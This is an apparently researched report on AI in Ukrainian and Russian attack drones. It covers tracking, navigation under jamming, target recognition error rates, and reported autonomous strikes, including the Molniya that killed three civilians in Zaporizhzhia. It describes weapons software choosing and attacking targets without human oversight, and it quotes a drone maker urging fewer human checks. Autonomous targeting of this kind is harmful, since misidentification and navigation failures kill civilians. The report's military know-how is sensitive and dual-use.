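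Range is difficult to extend because distant objects cover so few pixels. With the camera in the example above, a seven-metre tank seen from the side is about 26 pixels wide at 300 metres, 8 at 1 kilometre and 4 at 2 kilometres. *Cross-Modal UAV Object Tracking* (2026), which presents test videos for trackers, classes a target as low-resolution if the box around it covers fewer than 400 pixels. The tank's box is already below that threshold at 300 metres, where it covers about 230 pixels. A zoom lens would enlarge the tank but narrow the view, so a gust of wind or a sharp turn could more easily move the tank out of view.

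One Ukrainian manufacturer found that FPV cameras already failed at 500 metres, half of CSIS's average. Cameras and video quality may explain the gap. But according to the Institute for the Study of War, the same manufacturer found that terminal guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

The newer figures for small drones are no higher. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) describes the terminal phase as the last several hundred metres. In October 2026, a speaker quoted in Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026), from Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, said that the software could detect a target from a kilometre away and put a square around it before the pilot noticed anything. Larger drones may do better. According to 24 Kanal's *Новий "Шахед Сікер" розпізнає цілі за кілометри* (2026), the radio specialist Serhiy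 Beskrestnov said that a new Russian jet-powered drone can home in on an object from several kilometres away. It is much bigger than an FPV drone and has room for better optics.

The makers of two Ukrainian systems in the CSIS study say their systems can hit vehicles moving at up to 64 and 80 kilometres an hour, respectively. These figures don't show how often the systems succeed at those speeds.

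### Lost and swapped targets

If the truck passes behind a row of trees, the tracker has nothing to match. It may pick up the truck again on the other side, lose it, or lock onto something else. The tracker that ran at 46 frames a second had no way to recover a target once it was completely hidden. It also performed poorly on targets that were very small, camouflaged, or similar to their surroundings.

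Researchers call it an identity switch when a tracker settles on the wrong object. *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) describes how vehicles filmed from above are hidden by bridges, trees and buildings for a few frames and are given a new identity when they reappear. Its method made 58.7 per cent fewer of these switches than DeepSORT, an older tracker. In traffic monitoring, one of the intended uses, a switch makes the vehicle count wrong, but on an attack drone it could send the warhead into the wrong vehicle.

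A tracker has more trouble finding a target again after a long time out of view. *Semantic-Aware Temporal Adaptation for UAV Anti-UAV Tracking* (2026), on drones that follow other drones, found that the tracker's stored information could be out of date by the time the target reappeared. When several similar objects were in view, the tracker sometimes chose an "incorrect but visually plausible" location. The Russian Lancet that locked onto an armoured vehicle and then hit a pile of debris may have failed in this way, though the footage can't show what the software was doing.

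If engineers set a tracker to accept only patches that closely resemble the stored one, it will lose a truck that turns or drives into shadow. Looser matching keeps the tracker on the turning truck but makes it more likely to jump to another vehicle. A pilot with a working link can notice the jump and mark the truck again. Because the pilot can't do this once the link is lost, the designers have to decide in advance whether the drone should search, fly on to the last known position or abandon the attack.

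### Smoke, poor light and decoys

Smoke can hide a target and reduce the contrast a tracker depends on. Darkness does the same to an ordinary camera. A thermal camera works at night because it registers heat, but it has difficulty distinguishing a target from a background at about the same temperature. The test videos in *Cross-Modal UAV Object Tracking* cover 19 kinds of difficulty, including this "thermal crossover", fog, low light and similar objects nearby.

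Software sometimes identifies targets in poor visibility better than a pilot does. Axe reports that pilots in fog had to bring a drone within about 50 feet of a target before they could make out the shape of a vehicle, while drones with AI targeting picked out vehicles in poor visibility. But CSIS lists fog, rain, snow and night among the conditions that significantly weaken optical and infrared sensors. Both can be right, because an algorithm may detect contrast in thin fog that is too faint for a pilot to notice on a poor screen, while thick fog leaves little contrast for either to detect.

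Both armies also put out decoys, including inflatable tanks. If a pilot marks one, terminal guidance will steer the drone into it. Better tracking can't prevent this, because the pilot chose the wrong target before tracking started. Recognition software might help by warning the pilot. Ukraine's defence ministry says its systems use shape, surface texture and heat to tell real equipment from decoys, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. The ministry gives no error rates.

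The same article describes Russian vehicles painted with zebra-like stripes, which experts say are meant to confuse computer vision models trained on normal vehicle shapes and camouflage. The stripes should work less well against a tracker that follows whatever the pilot has marked, and their bold pattern might even make the vehicle easier to follow.

### Why position errors grow

Terminal guidance requires only the target's position in the image, but a drone flying a long route also needs its own position on a map, which it normally gets from satellites. When jamming blocks the satellite signal, the drone has to work out its position from its last known location and its movement since then, a method called dead reckoning.

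Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, can do this without any outside signal. But the computer has to add up acceleration to get speed, and then add up speed to get distance, so a constant error in measured acceleration produces a position error that grows with the square of time:

*position error = ½ × acceleration error × time²*

Suppose a drone's acceleration sensor is wrong by 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity. The drone's estimated position is then off by 18 metres after one minute, 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes, and about 16 kilometres after half an hour. A drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour covers 100 kilometres in that half hour.

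A camera slows the growth of the drone's position error. Software picks out distinctive points on the ground, such as the corner of a roof, and measures how far they shift between frames. It uses this shift and the drone's height to calculate how far the drone has moved. The error in this method, called visual odometry, grows mainly with the distance flown, so a drone whose distance measurements are consistently 1 per cent too long will be wrong by 1 kilometre after flying 100.

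A drone can easily misjudge the distance it has flown by 1 per cent. A single camera can't measure distance without another source of scale, because the same shift in the picture could come from a short movement close to the ground or a longer one higher up. If the drone is 300 metres above the ground and its software takes the height as 303 metres, it overestimates every movement by 1 per cent. Errors in direction add to this. A heading that is wrong by one degree puts the drone 1.75 kilometres to one side after 100 kilometres, even if the distance is exactly right.

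Visual-inertial odometry, which combines a camera with inertial sensors, tracks position more accurately than either does alone. *A robust baro-radar-inertial odometry m-estimator for multicopter navigation in cities and forests* (2024) cites errors as low as 0.3 per cent for well-tuned systems, or 300 metres over 100 kilometres. In its own experiments, which used radar instead of a camera, the horizontal error was 0.5 per cent when a person carried the equipment and almost 2.5 per cent when a drone did. The researchers blamed vibration, which disturbs the sensors that measure rotation.

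### Long flights with a camera alone

*Evaluation of Monocular SLAM Systems on High-Altitude Nadir UAV Footage* (Spagnolo, Dobrevski and Skočaj, 2026) tested how well five programs could reconstruct a drone's flight path using only video of the ground. All five build a map of what the camera has seen, and most can use it to correct their position estimates when the camera returns to a place it has already filmed.

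On five short flights by a consumer drone, the most accurate navigation program had an average error of 0.53 per cent of the distance flown. Across all the test flights, the best program's average error was 2.88 per cent. On simulated routes of 57 to 84 kilometres over Ljubljana, Graz and Venice, one program had an average error of 31 metres on one route, but every other result was off by 1.1 to 3.8 kilometres. On long helicopter flights over the American countryside, no program produced a usable path.

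A drone in combat could do worse than this. Before measuring the errors, Spagnolo and colleagues shifted, rotated and rescaled each estimated path to fit the true one as closely as possible. A drone in flight has no true path to compare with, so it can't correct its estimate this way. Three of the programs also needed too much computing power to run in real time on a small aircraft. But the test was harder than real flight in one way, because it left out the inertial sensors and altimeters that real drones carry.

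A one-way attack drone rarely passes over the same ground twice, so it gains little from correcting navigation errors at familiar places. Even when the simulated routes did return to an earlier spot, the programs sometimes failed to recognize it or treated two places hundreds of metres apart as the same one.

### Skydio's move from 30 to 300 metres

Skydio, an American manufacturer, had used visual-inertial odometry for years, but according to CSIS the method worked only below 30 metres because the cameras picked up too few usable features from higher up. This was a serious limit for the company's X10D, a reconnaissance drone that Ukrainian crews use to find targets for artillery and other drones. Skydio raised the limit to 300 metres by improving its geometric methods and drawing on its large store of flight data.

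Height makes the measurement harder. With the camera in the earlier example, a sideways movement of one metre shifts the image of the ground by about 37 pixels at 30 metres but by fewer than 4 at 300 metres. An error of half a pixel therefore represents ten times as much distance at 300 metres. The ground also looks flatter from high up, which removes the differences in depth that help software tell a turn from a sideways movement.

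Skydio's 2024 talk *From innovation to action* describes a test for Ukraine's defence ministry in July of that year. The drone flew for almost 30 minutes in rain and under electronic attack, and landed about 20 feet from its operator. On another flight in Ukraine, the satellite position disappeared for a time, and when it came back, the camera-based estimate was still close to it. The results are encouraging, but they come from the manufacturer, which didn't say how far the drone had flown. A round trip may also make the method look more accurate than it is, because some errors on the way out can cancel on the way back.

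Visual-inertial odometry measures movement from a starting point, which someone still has to supply. Skydio added a feature that lets the operator give the drone its approximate position and heading. The company acknowledged that visual-inertial odometry fails when it is too dark or the ground has too few features, and that it had not solved navigation over open water. If the drone can't navigate by camera, it flies in the approximate direction of its operator until it regains the link. That works for a reconnaissance drone that is meant to come home, but it doesn't help an attack drone reach its target.

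A later Skydio product page refers to visual navigation at "high altitudes up to several kilometers". It is unclear whether this is a height or a distance, and the page gives no test results.

### Matching the ground to stored images

A drone can remove the accumulated error by comparing what its camera shows with stored satellite pictures of the route. *Exploring the best way for UAV visual localization* (2025) calls this absolute localisation and notes that it doesn't drift, because each match gives a position that doesn't depend on the previous one.

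The two methods work well together. If visual odometry drifts by 1 per cent and the drone finds a good match every 5 kilometres, the error grows to about 50 metres before each match reduces it. After 100 kilometres the drone is within about 50 metres of its estimated position, plus any error in the last match, instead of 1 kilometre off. Visual odometry also makes matching easier by narrowing the search. *SatFix* (2026), for example, uses a single slanted view from a drone to find the drone's position within a region already known to contain it. If the drone goes too long without a match, that region grows and includes more places that look alike.

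However, *LSVL* (2022) located a drone on a map of up to 100 square kilometres without a starting estimate of its position. After 23 to 44 updates, the error was 12.6 to 18.7 metres, even when the camera showed winter and the map showed summer.

Matching tends to be easier from high up, where the camera's view looks more like a satellite picture. Below about 300 metres, and especially with a slanting camera, buildings hide one another and show their walls instead of their roofs. Visual odometry tends to work better at low altitude, where the ground shifts more in the picture, so no single height suits both methods.

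### Long-range Ukrainian strikes

Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a strip of Russian electronic warfare about 60 kilometres wide along the border, according to CSIS. A navigation error of 1 per cent of the distance flown would put a drone 600 metres off course after crossing that strip, and 12.5 kilometres off after flying the 1,250 kilometres to one of the more distant targets. An industry representative told CSIS that some of these drones compare sensor images with stored satellite and terrain data. Planners lay out their routes to avoid air defences, usually with more than 1,000 waypoints.

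The best-known of these aircraft is the Lyutyi, reportedly responsible for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. It can fly parts of the route by itself, but a person mainly controls the final approach. This is the reverse of an FPV drone, where the pilot flies most of the way and software finishes the attack. One Lyutyi operator said that missions often went ahead without a video channel, and Ukrainian officials declined to tell CSIS how operators stayed in contact with the drone.

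By 2026, matching had spread to drones with shorter ranges. The defence ministry told Euromaidan Press that its middle-strike drones compare roads, rivers and the shape of the land with high-resolution satellite images. The ministry said an operator flies the drone to a chosen part of the map, where software takes over. Trench Art's *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (2026) describes Ukraine's special operations forces using the same technique as a backup when weather, terrain or jamming breaks the link. It credits American industry with pioneering the technique decades ago.

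Russia has also adopted image-based navigation. In *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, Murdoch (2026) reports a warning from Beskrestnov that the Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed, can now navigate by stored pictures of the terrain. Ukraine defends against these drones partly by jamming satellite signals, and jamming will become less effective as more of them carry such pictures.

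### Snow, water, darkness and old pictures

Visual odometry needs points that it can find again in the next frame, and fresh snow has very few. *One year in a forest* (2026) recorded a ground robot's journeys through subarctic woodland in summer and winter and tested three visual methods. Flat, featureless snow was the main cause of position error for all three. Ploughed roads caused less trouble because the snow on them was less uniform. A drone can't count on having a ploughed road below it, but from higher up it may see trees, fences and tracks that break up the snow.

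Repetitive surroundings can be as hard to navigate by camera as empty ones, because one point looks much like the next. D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Not Losing Your Way*, had an inspection drone drop markers on the ground and make marks on walls to give its camera something to follow. In corridor tests, this cut the position error by about 35 per cent. An attack drone crossing a snowfield at speed can't mark its route this way, and in the group's simulations, failures were more frequent at higher cruising speeds.

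Map matching has trouble in many of the same places. *Beyond Matching to Tiles* (2026) tested a matching system in four cities and found larger errors where there was little structure or where different areas looked alike. In one city, the system's heading errors were larger around the central river. Ukraine's defence ministry names rivers among its landmarks, but a river's course is distinctive only if the picture includes its banks, because a picture filled with water could come from anywhere along the river.

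Stored images also go out of date. *Beyond Matching to Tiles* found that changes in light, colour and the scene itself reduced accuracy when the drone and satellite pictures came from different times. *LSVL* shows that software can learn to ignore much of the difference between summer and winter, but it is harder to allow for a new road or a village that shelling has flattened since the satellite passed over. A planner needs recent images near the front, where the ground changes fastest, but may be able to use older ones farther back.

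At night, an ordinary camera may not capture enough detail for either method. Thermal cameras help to some extent, but satellite maps normally show the ground in visible light, so the software has to match two very different kinds of image.

### Who chooses the target

People choose the target in both cases. Before a Lyutyi mission, analysts pick the target and give the operator a plan of 15 to 20 pages. On an FPV drone, the pilot picks the target by placing the square on it.

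Ukraine's defence ministry told Euromaidan Press that, near the end of the flight, software on the newer middle-strike drones looks for military equipment and places the tracking marker itself. The drone can then follow and approach the target as if a pilot had marked it.

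## When the drone chooses the target itself

Ukraine's newer middle-strike drones can place their own tracking marker because they carry automatic target recognition, software that detects, classifies and tracks objects in sensor data. On most drones, this software only draws a square around a possible target, such as something that looks like a truck, and the pilot decides whether to attack. A small change to the software would let it start the attack itself, but then nobody would have a chance to notice if it had mistaken a bus for a truck.

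### Detection, classification and tracking

Detection uses a neural network that developers train on thousands of pictures in which people have outlined and labelled vehicles. In flight, the network searches each video frame for areas that resemble those examples, puts a box around each one and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software ignores any box that scores below a threshold chosen by the developers.

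Classification assigns the contents of the box to a type, such as tank, truck or car. Many programs detect and classify in one pass, but the two steps can fail separately. The software may miss a vehicle, or find it and mislabel it. It can assign only the types on its list. If the developers left out ambulances, it will probably label an ambulance as a truck or a van.

Tracking connects the boxes from one frame to the next. Terminal guidance needs this to stay on a target, and recognition software can also use it to combine evidence across frames. Suppose the software mislabels a parked bus as a military vehicle in 2 per cent of frames, and each mistake is independent of the others. Over 100 frames, or a few seconds of video, the chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. If the software reacts only when at least half of those frames have the military label, the chance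 of a wrong reaction is practically zero. But real mistakes are not independent, because a bus that looks like an army truck from one angle and in one light will look like one in nearly every frame. Waiting for frames to agree therefore helps less than it would if the mistakes were independent.

### False alarms when targets are rare

Take hypothetical software that flags 95 per cent of the military vehicles it sees and, by mistake, 2 per cent of the civilian ones. On the roads it searches, civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by 50 to 1. If 100 military and 5,000 civilian vehicles pass in front of the camera, the software flags 95 military vehicles and 100 civilian ones. Only 95 of its 195 flags, or about 49 per cent, are right. In general:

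*share of flags that are right = (d × m) ÷ (d × m + f × c)*

Here *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate, and *m* and *c* are the numbers of military and civilian vehicles. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this software as 98 per cent accurate, because it classifies 4,995 of the 5,100 vehicles correctly. Nearly all of those are civilian vehicles that it rightly ignores.

The result depends heavily on where the drone is searching:

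| Civilian vehicles for each military one | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 5 | 90% |
| 50 | 49% |
| 500 | 9% |

The software is the same in every row, so whoever chooses the search area greatly affects how many mistakes the drone makes, even if they never see a target. A track used only by army supply trucks might resemble the top row, and a main road through a town might resemble the bottom row.

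Where civilian vehicles outnumber military ones 50 to 1, finding every military vehicle would raise the share of correct flags only from 49 to 50 per cent. For 99 per cent of its flags to be correct, the software would have to cut its false alarms from one civilian vehicle in 50 to about one in 5,200. Developers can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for a flag, but the software then misses more real targets. If a stricter setting flagged 70 per cent of military vehicles and 0.2 per cent of civilian ones, about 88 per cent of its flags would be correct, but it would miss 30 of the 100 military vehicles. A one-way drone that finds nothing usually crashes when its battery or fuel runs out, which gives an army a reason to prefer the looser setting.

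When the software only advises, a false alarm takes a moment of the pilot's attention. If a pilot checked all 195 flags, rejected nine out of ten of the false ones and wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the real ones, about 90 military and 10 civilian vehicles would remain. About 90 per cent of the attacks would then hit military vehicles. This is probably too optimistic, because a pilot looking at the same blurred picture will tend to make the same mistakes as the software. If nobody checks, a drone that dives on the first vehicle it flags will hit a civilian one about half the time.

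### Published error rates

Neither army publishes the two rates needed for the calculation. The closest public figures are American and several years old. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time. Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis system, did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Current software probably does better. The figures also don't include how often Maven reported a tank where there was none, the rate that matters most when civilian vehicles are common.

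In 2021 an American general described a more worrying failure to Defense One. Developers had trained an experimental program to find a missile in images taken at a slant. When the Air Force tested it on images of several missiles taken from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence scores suggested 90 per cent. A drone that attacks by itself can rely only on such a score. Requiring a high score before an attack offers little protection if the score stays high when the software is wrong, and a cheap drone will often see targets from angles and in weather that its training images didn't cover.

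### Decoys, surrender and friendly forces

An inflatable tank can fool a pilot as well as a program, but a pilot who has seen it in the same field for three days may become suspicious. A single-use drone doesn't have that history unless somebody has loaded it. If decoys are as common as real tanks and look the same to the software, half of the drones that find a "tank" will be wasted on decoys. Hitting a decoy wastes a drone, but hitting a misidentified bus can kill its passengers, so one overall error rate can combine very different kinds of harm.

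Surrender is harder for software to recognise than a vehicle, because it depends on what a person is doing and what has just happened. In May 2023 a Ukrainian drone crew was attacking a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut when he gestured to the drone that he wanted to surrender. The crew dropped him a note, and he followed the drone to the Ukrainian lines, The Wall Street Journal later reported. A program trained to find people would have continued to identify him as a person without recognising that he was surrendering. Developers could add raised hands to the types it recognises, but soldiers also surrender by lying down, dropping a weapon or waving any cloth they have, and wounded soldiers may be unable to signal at all.

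Both armies use Soviet-designed tanks, and each has captured and reused the other's, so a tank's outline doesn't reveal which side it belongs to. Crews paint identifying marks on their vehicles, but mud and nets cover them. Operators can send the drone only where there are no friendly troops, but this precaution depends on the drone navigating accurately. If a drone navigating by camera is 1 kilometre off course, it will search the wrong area, where there may be friendly troops.

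### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts made the first widely discussed claim of this kind, about fighting in Libya a year earlier. Forces of the government in Tripoli had pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. The panel wrote that armed drones, or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, had "hunted down and remotely engaged" those troops. It said the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter with an explosive charge, was programmed to attack without a data link to its operator.

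The claim is weaker than many headlines suggested. The panel mentioned piloted and autonomous weapons in the same sentence and didn't attribute a particular attack to either. It didn't report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or show that any crew had used the autonomous mode. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. The panel didn't report what the crews had decided before launch. The case therefore shows at most that such a weapon was present in a war.

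### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar

Alexander Kokhanovskyy gave a more specific account of ten autonomous quadcopters. dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, which summarises his interview with New Scientist, says that the Ukrainian military launched them near the eastern cities of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Each drone was to fly 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to "Terminator mode", in which software looked for targets and attacked them. The drones had no video feed or other link to their crew, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. People therefore chose the area and the time but did not choose or see the individual targets.

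"Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. If this is taken literally, the software only has to find people and vehicles. It doesn't have to tell soldiers from civilians, because the crew has assumed that everyone in the area is an enemy. That assumption may often be right near the front line, but several hundred residents were still living in Chasiv Yar in the spring of 2024, and a drone with these instructions would have treated them as targets.

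The evidence for the deaths is an inspection some time after the attack. InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site, reports that destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers were in the area. dev.ua mentions several soldiers and a truck, while Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) gives two soldiers. Without video, nobody can show that the quadcopters killed these men. Artillery and piloted drones were hitting the same ground, and some of the dead may have been there before the test. An inspection also can't show what the drones passed over or what they attacked and missed.

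Even the date of the test is uncertain. InternetUA places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which would fit 2023 better than 2024, when Russian troops were attacking at Chasiv Yar, but most other accounts give 2024.

Kokhanovskyy co-owns a drone company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, and he thinks Ukraine should relax its rules against software making the final choice of target. According to Small Wars Journal, he is now building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step. Tom's Hardware reported that he told New Scientist about the test at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, but that isn't official confirmation. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and probably won't, because it officially says it has no such weapons in service.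 Kyiv's silence is therefore little evidence either way.

The same article overlooks the UN panel's earlier report on Libya when it says that the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat. There were also accounts in 2023, cited by New Scientist and repeated by dev.ua, of Ukrainian drones that found and attacked targets without human help, though only vehicles, not infantry.

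### The V2U and a Ukrainian swarm

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published a description of a Russian attack drone, the V2U. It said the drone could search for and select targets by itself, that it navigated by comparing camera images with stored pictures, and that Russian forces were using it in the Sumy region in north-eastern Ukraine. The agency had recovered wreckage, so its account of the hardware is probably reliable. Wreckage is weaker evidence of how Russian crews used the drone, because they might have sent it to hunt along a road or given it one building to hit. The agency did not identify any victim of an attack in which the software chose the target, and The Insider says nobody had reported deaths from Russian tests of this kind before July 2026.

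Three months later, Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) relayed reports of Ukrainian drones that coordinated with one another and chose when and how to attack. That goes beyond terminal guidance, because the pilot no longer times the strike. But the report doesn't establish that software picked the target, since a group of drones can divide the work and choose when to dive even if a person has told them which trench to hit.

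Kateryna Bondar wrote the CSIS study that found no full autonomy on the battlefield. In March 2025, she told Nover in an interview for *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that she had written it because her contacts in the Ukrainian military said they were far from "real killer robots". About seventeen months later, she commented on three deaths in Zaporizhzhia.

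### Drones without antennas

The Molniya ("lightning") is a cheap fixed-wing drone that Russia makes in large numbers. A remote pilot flies most of them by radio. Ukrainian officials told The New York Times that Russia had been testing a pilotless version at Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine, since May 2026.

Reports of these drones appeared before anybody died. In late June, Ukrainian units near the city shot down Molniyas "equipped with artificial intelligence elements" for the first time, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026). On 1 July the radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, described a Molniya that had attacked a Ukrainian position with only a camera and a computer on board and no control antenna. Two days later the Ukrainian news site DSnews reported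 his warning that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas in large numbers around Zaporizhzhia.

The timing makes it unlikely that Ukrainian officials invented the autonomous drone to explain the later deaths. But all the reports come from the Ukrainian side, so they are not independent of one another.

### The strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July a Molniya drone exploded at or near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August The New York Times published an investigation of the attack that relied on Ukrainian air-defence officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this drone and others like it.

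The fullest summary of their account is *NYT* (2026), by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza. An operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and it used stored images of the terrain to stay on course. Near the station, software was to look for the types of object it had learned to recognise, such as propane tanks, and steer the drone into one. People chose the site and left the exact aim point to the software.

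The drone did not reach a propane tank. It failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

### Evidence for a machine's choice

The investigators' first clue was that the drones carried video cameras but had no antenna for sending the picture to an operator or receiving commands. Ukrainian air-defence officials also said that one of the drones had flown in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Together, these findings strongly suggest that nobody was steering. They don't show that software chose the target, because a drone flying to programmed coordinates, as Russia's Shaheds have done for years, would also be silent.

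Investigators found a small commercial computer made by Nvidia, the American chip company, inside the drones. Nvidia confirmed from the newspaper's photographs that the module was its own, but said it did not sell the product in Russia. Bondar called the modules the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with AI, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). But a drone also needs such a computer to navigate by comparing camera images of the ground with stored ones, so finding one doesn't by itself show that the drone selects targets.

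The computer's contents were not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine both the terrain images and the code. They said the code listed the kinds of object the drone was to recognise and attack. A drone that only needs to find its way has no use for such a list. If the experts described the code correctly, the list is the best evidence that the designers meant the software to make the final choice of target.

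Some of the drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to explode, so their computers survived, and the investigators were lucky that these were not encrypted. A one-way drone usually destroys its own records. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a data link may also leave no operator logs or video, which makes unlawful attacks easier to deny. If Russian engineers encrypt the next version, investigators may find the same hardware but be unable to learn what it was meant to target.

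### Doubts about the fatal drone

Accounts of the investigation disagree on which drone's computer the experts examined. Meduza says it came from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Tu.no says the data came from drones that had not exploded, which would exclude the one that killed three people. Tom's Hardware says investigators had modules both from this attack and from intact test drones. All three could be partly right, since the attack involved several drones. Evidence from another drone of the same type shows what the fatal one was probably carrying, but it can't show that the software was the same version or that it was working.

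Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two drones, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each. Meduza points out that the newspaper did not show the remains of the fatal drone. Readers have only the word of Ukrainian officials about that drone. Ukraine is a party to the war, but its officials did let outsiders see closely related hardware.

Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* says that the drone was initially targeting propane tanks before it hit the wall of the building. That may describe its purpose, but nobody outside Russia can say whether the software had already picked out a tank or the drone was still following its programmed route. If it was still following the route, a navigation failure killed the three people, and the software had not yet made the choice that the case is known for.

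Either way, the victims died because the drone failed to avoid a building, not because the software mistook them for a military target. A pilot with a working video link might have pulled up in time, though pilots hit buildings too. Error rates for recognition software don't include this kind of accident, because they measure only whether the software labels objects correctly.

Better recognition would not have made the attack safe for civilians either. If the drone had found and hit a propane tank, the software would have worked as intended, and the explosion could have killed more people at the station. Russian commanders had chosen petrol stations deliberately. On the morning of 6 July, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that Russian forces were attacking more than one station in the city. Three weeks later, Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 9, injure almost 70 across Ukraine*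 (2026) described a systematic campaign against stations across the country. The people who chose these sites are mainly responsible for putting civilians in danger.

Whether the drone "selected its target" depends on what counts as the target. An operator selected the petrol station, and the software was to select a propane tank from whatever was in view. If the station was the target, the software only decided where to hit it, much as terminal guidance decides which part of an armoured vehicle to hit when nobody corrects it. It makes more sense to call the propane tank the target if the software would also have accepted one in the yard next door, but the published accounts don't specify how far from the programmed point it could search.

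### Conflicting reports of what the drone hit

Ukrainian officials described the attack differently on the day. The regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, said the drone had struck the grounds of the petrol station and damaged cars there. The Ukrainian news site Glavnoe printed his statement that evening with a photograph of a damaged car at the station. By then the emergency service had counted two dead, an 18-year-old woman and a 41-year-old man, and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station* put the attack in the afternoon, but the emergency service said it happened in the morning.

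Officials often correct details like the death toll and the young woman's age, but the conflicting accounts of where the drone hit are harder to explain. The blast at the wall may have been close enough to damage cars on the forecourt, and the governor may have described it imprecisely. Another drone from the same group may also have hit the station itself. If so, the early reports could combine the effects of two explosions, and it would matter which one killed the victims. The later account is more likely to be right about the wall because it is more detailed and comes from people who examined the wreckage.

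### The Russian response

Meduza and The Insider quote no Russian official in their accounts of the investigation. Life.ru, a Russian news site that receives state funding, published the closest thing to a reply on 1 July, before the strike. It repeated Beskrestnov's description of a Molniya without an antenna and presented it as a sign of progress in the Russian arms industry. The site didn't dispute that the drone had flown without an operator, but it was relaying a Ukrainian claim that flattered Russia and added no evidence of its own. Its article is therefore not an admission by the Russian government.

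Bondar called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting had killed civilians. That wording does not rule out earlier deaths that nobody documented, Russian soldiers killed by Ukrainian drones, or any deaths caused by the Kargu-2. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports more broadly that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. That goes too far, because landmines also kill without one, and Russia has laid many of them in Ukraine.

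### Ukraine's tests in Crimea

Ukraine has been testing similar software against Russian forces. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, told The New York Times in an article published on 31 July 2026 that the armed forces were trying out systems that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. His account is stronger evidence than a manufacturer's because he had recently run the ministry, and it is hard to reconcile with Kyiv's official position. Meduza, which reported the remark, added that nobody had reported any deaths from these attacks.

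Fedorov confirmed that the tests exist but did not explain how they work. The public doesn't know which types of target the software may attack, how large an area it searches or whether a person can still call off an attack. The type of target matters because Crimea has a large civilian population. A drone looking for air-defence radars there has a much easier task than one looking for trucks, since few civilian objects resemble a radar and the roads are full of civilian trucks.

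Other claims are less specific. The title of a report by Martyshchenko quotes someone as saying that a drone found its target and hit it "without an operator". But the function a speaker describes in the report is the square that software places around a distant target, and a pilot could still be giving approval. Developers also say that Ukrainian interceptor drones have begun shooting down Shaheds autonomously. Very few objects in the night sky over a front line are civilian, so software choosing among them can be right nearly every time even if it mistakes civilian objects for targets at a rate that would be disastrous on a road.

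## How combat data and fast procurement improve the software

Developers make recognition software more accurate mainly by training it on more and better examples, and drone crews in Ukraine film new examples every day. These go out of date as both armies keep changing their vehicles, camouflage and tactics, so an army gains from using new footage to update its software quickly, as well as from having a lot of footage.

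### From a recorded strike to a new model

The cycle begins with video from the attacking drone, which transmits until it explodes or loses its link. A second drone often films the result. Units submit the videos to DELTA, Ukraine's battlefield data system, which also gives commanders a shared map of the fighting. According to the President of Ukraine (2026), drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in 2025, and the military has a record of each strike.

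Crews also film many hours in which they hit nothing. Gizmodo's *Ukraine Is Using Millions of Hours of Drone Footage to Train AI* describes OCHI, a system that originally showed video from nearby crews on one screen and later became a source of training material. OCHI had about 2 million hours of footage and was growing by more than six terabytes a day. Forces News reports that Ukraine's footage amounted to 228 years in 2024, which is also about 2 million hours. The figure is therefore probably a running total, although Litnarovych took it to be the footage from 2024 alone.

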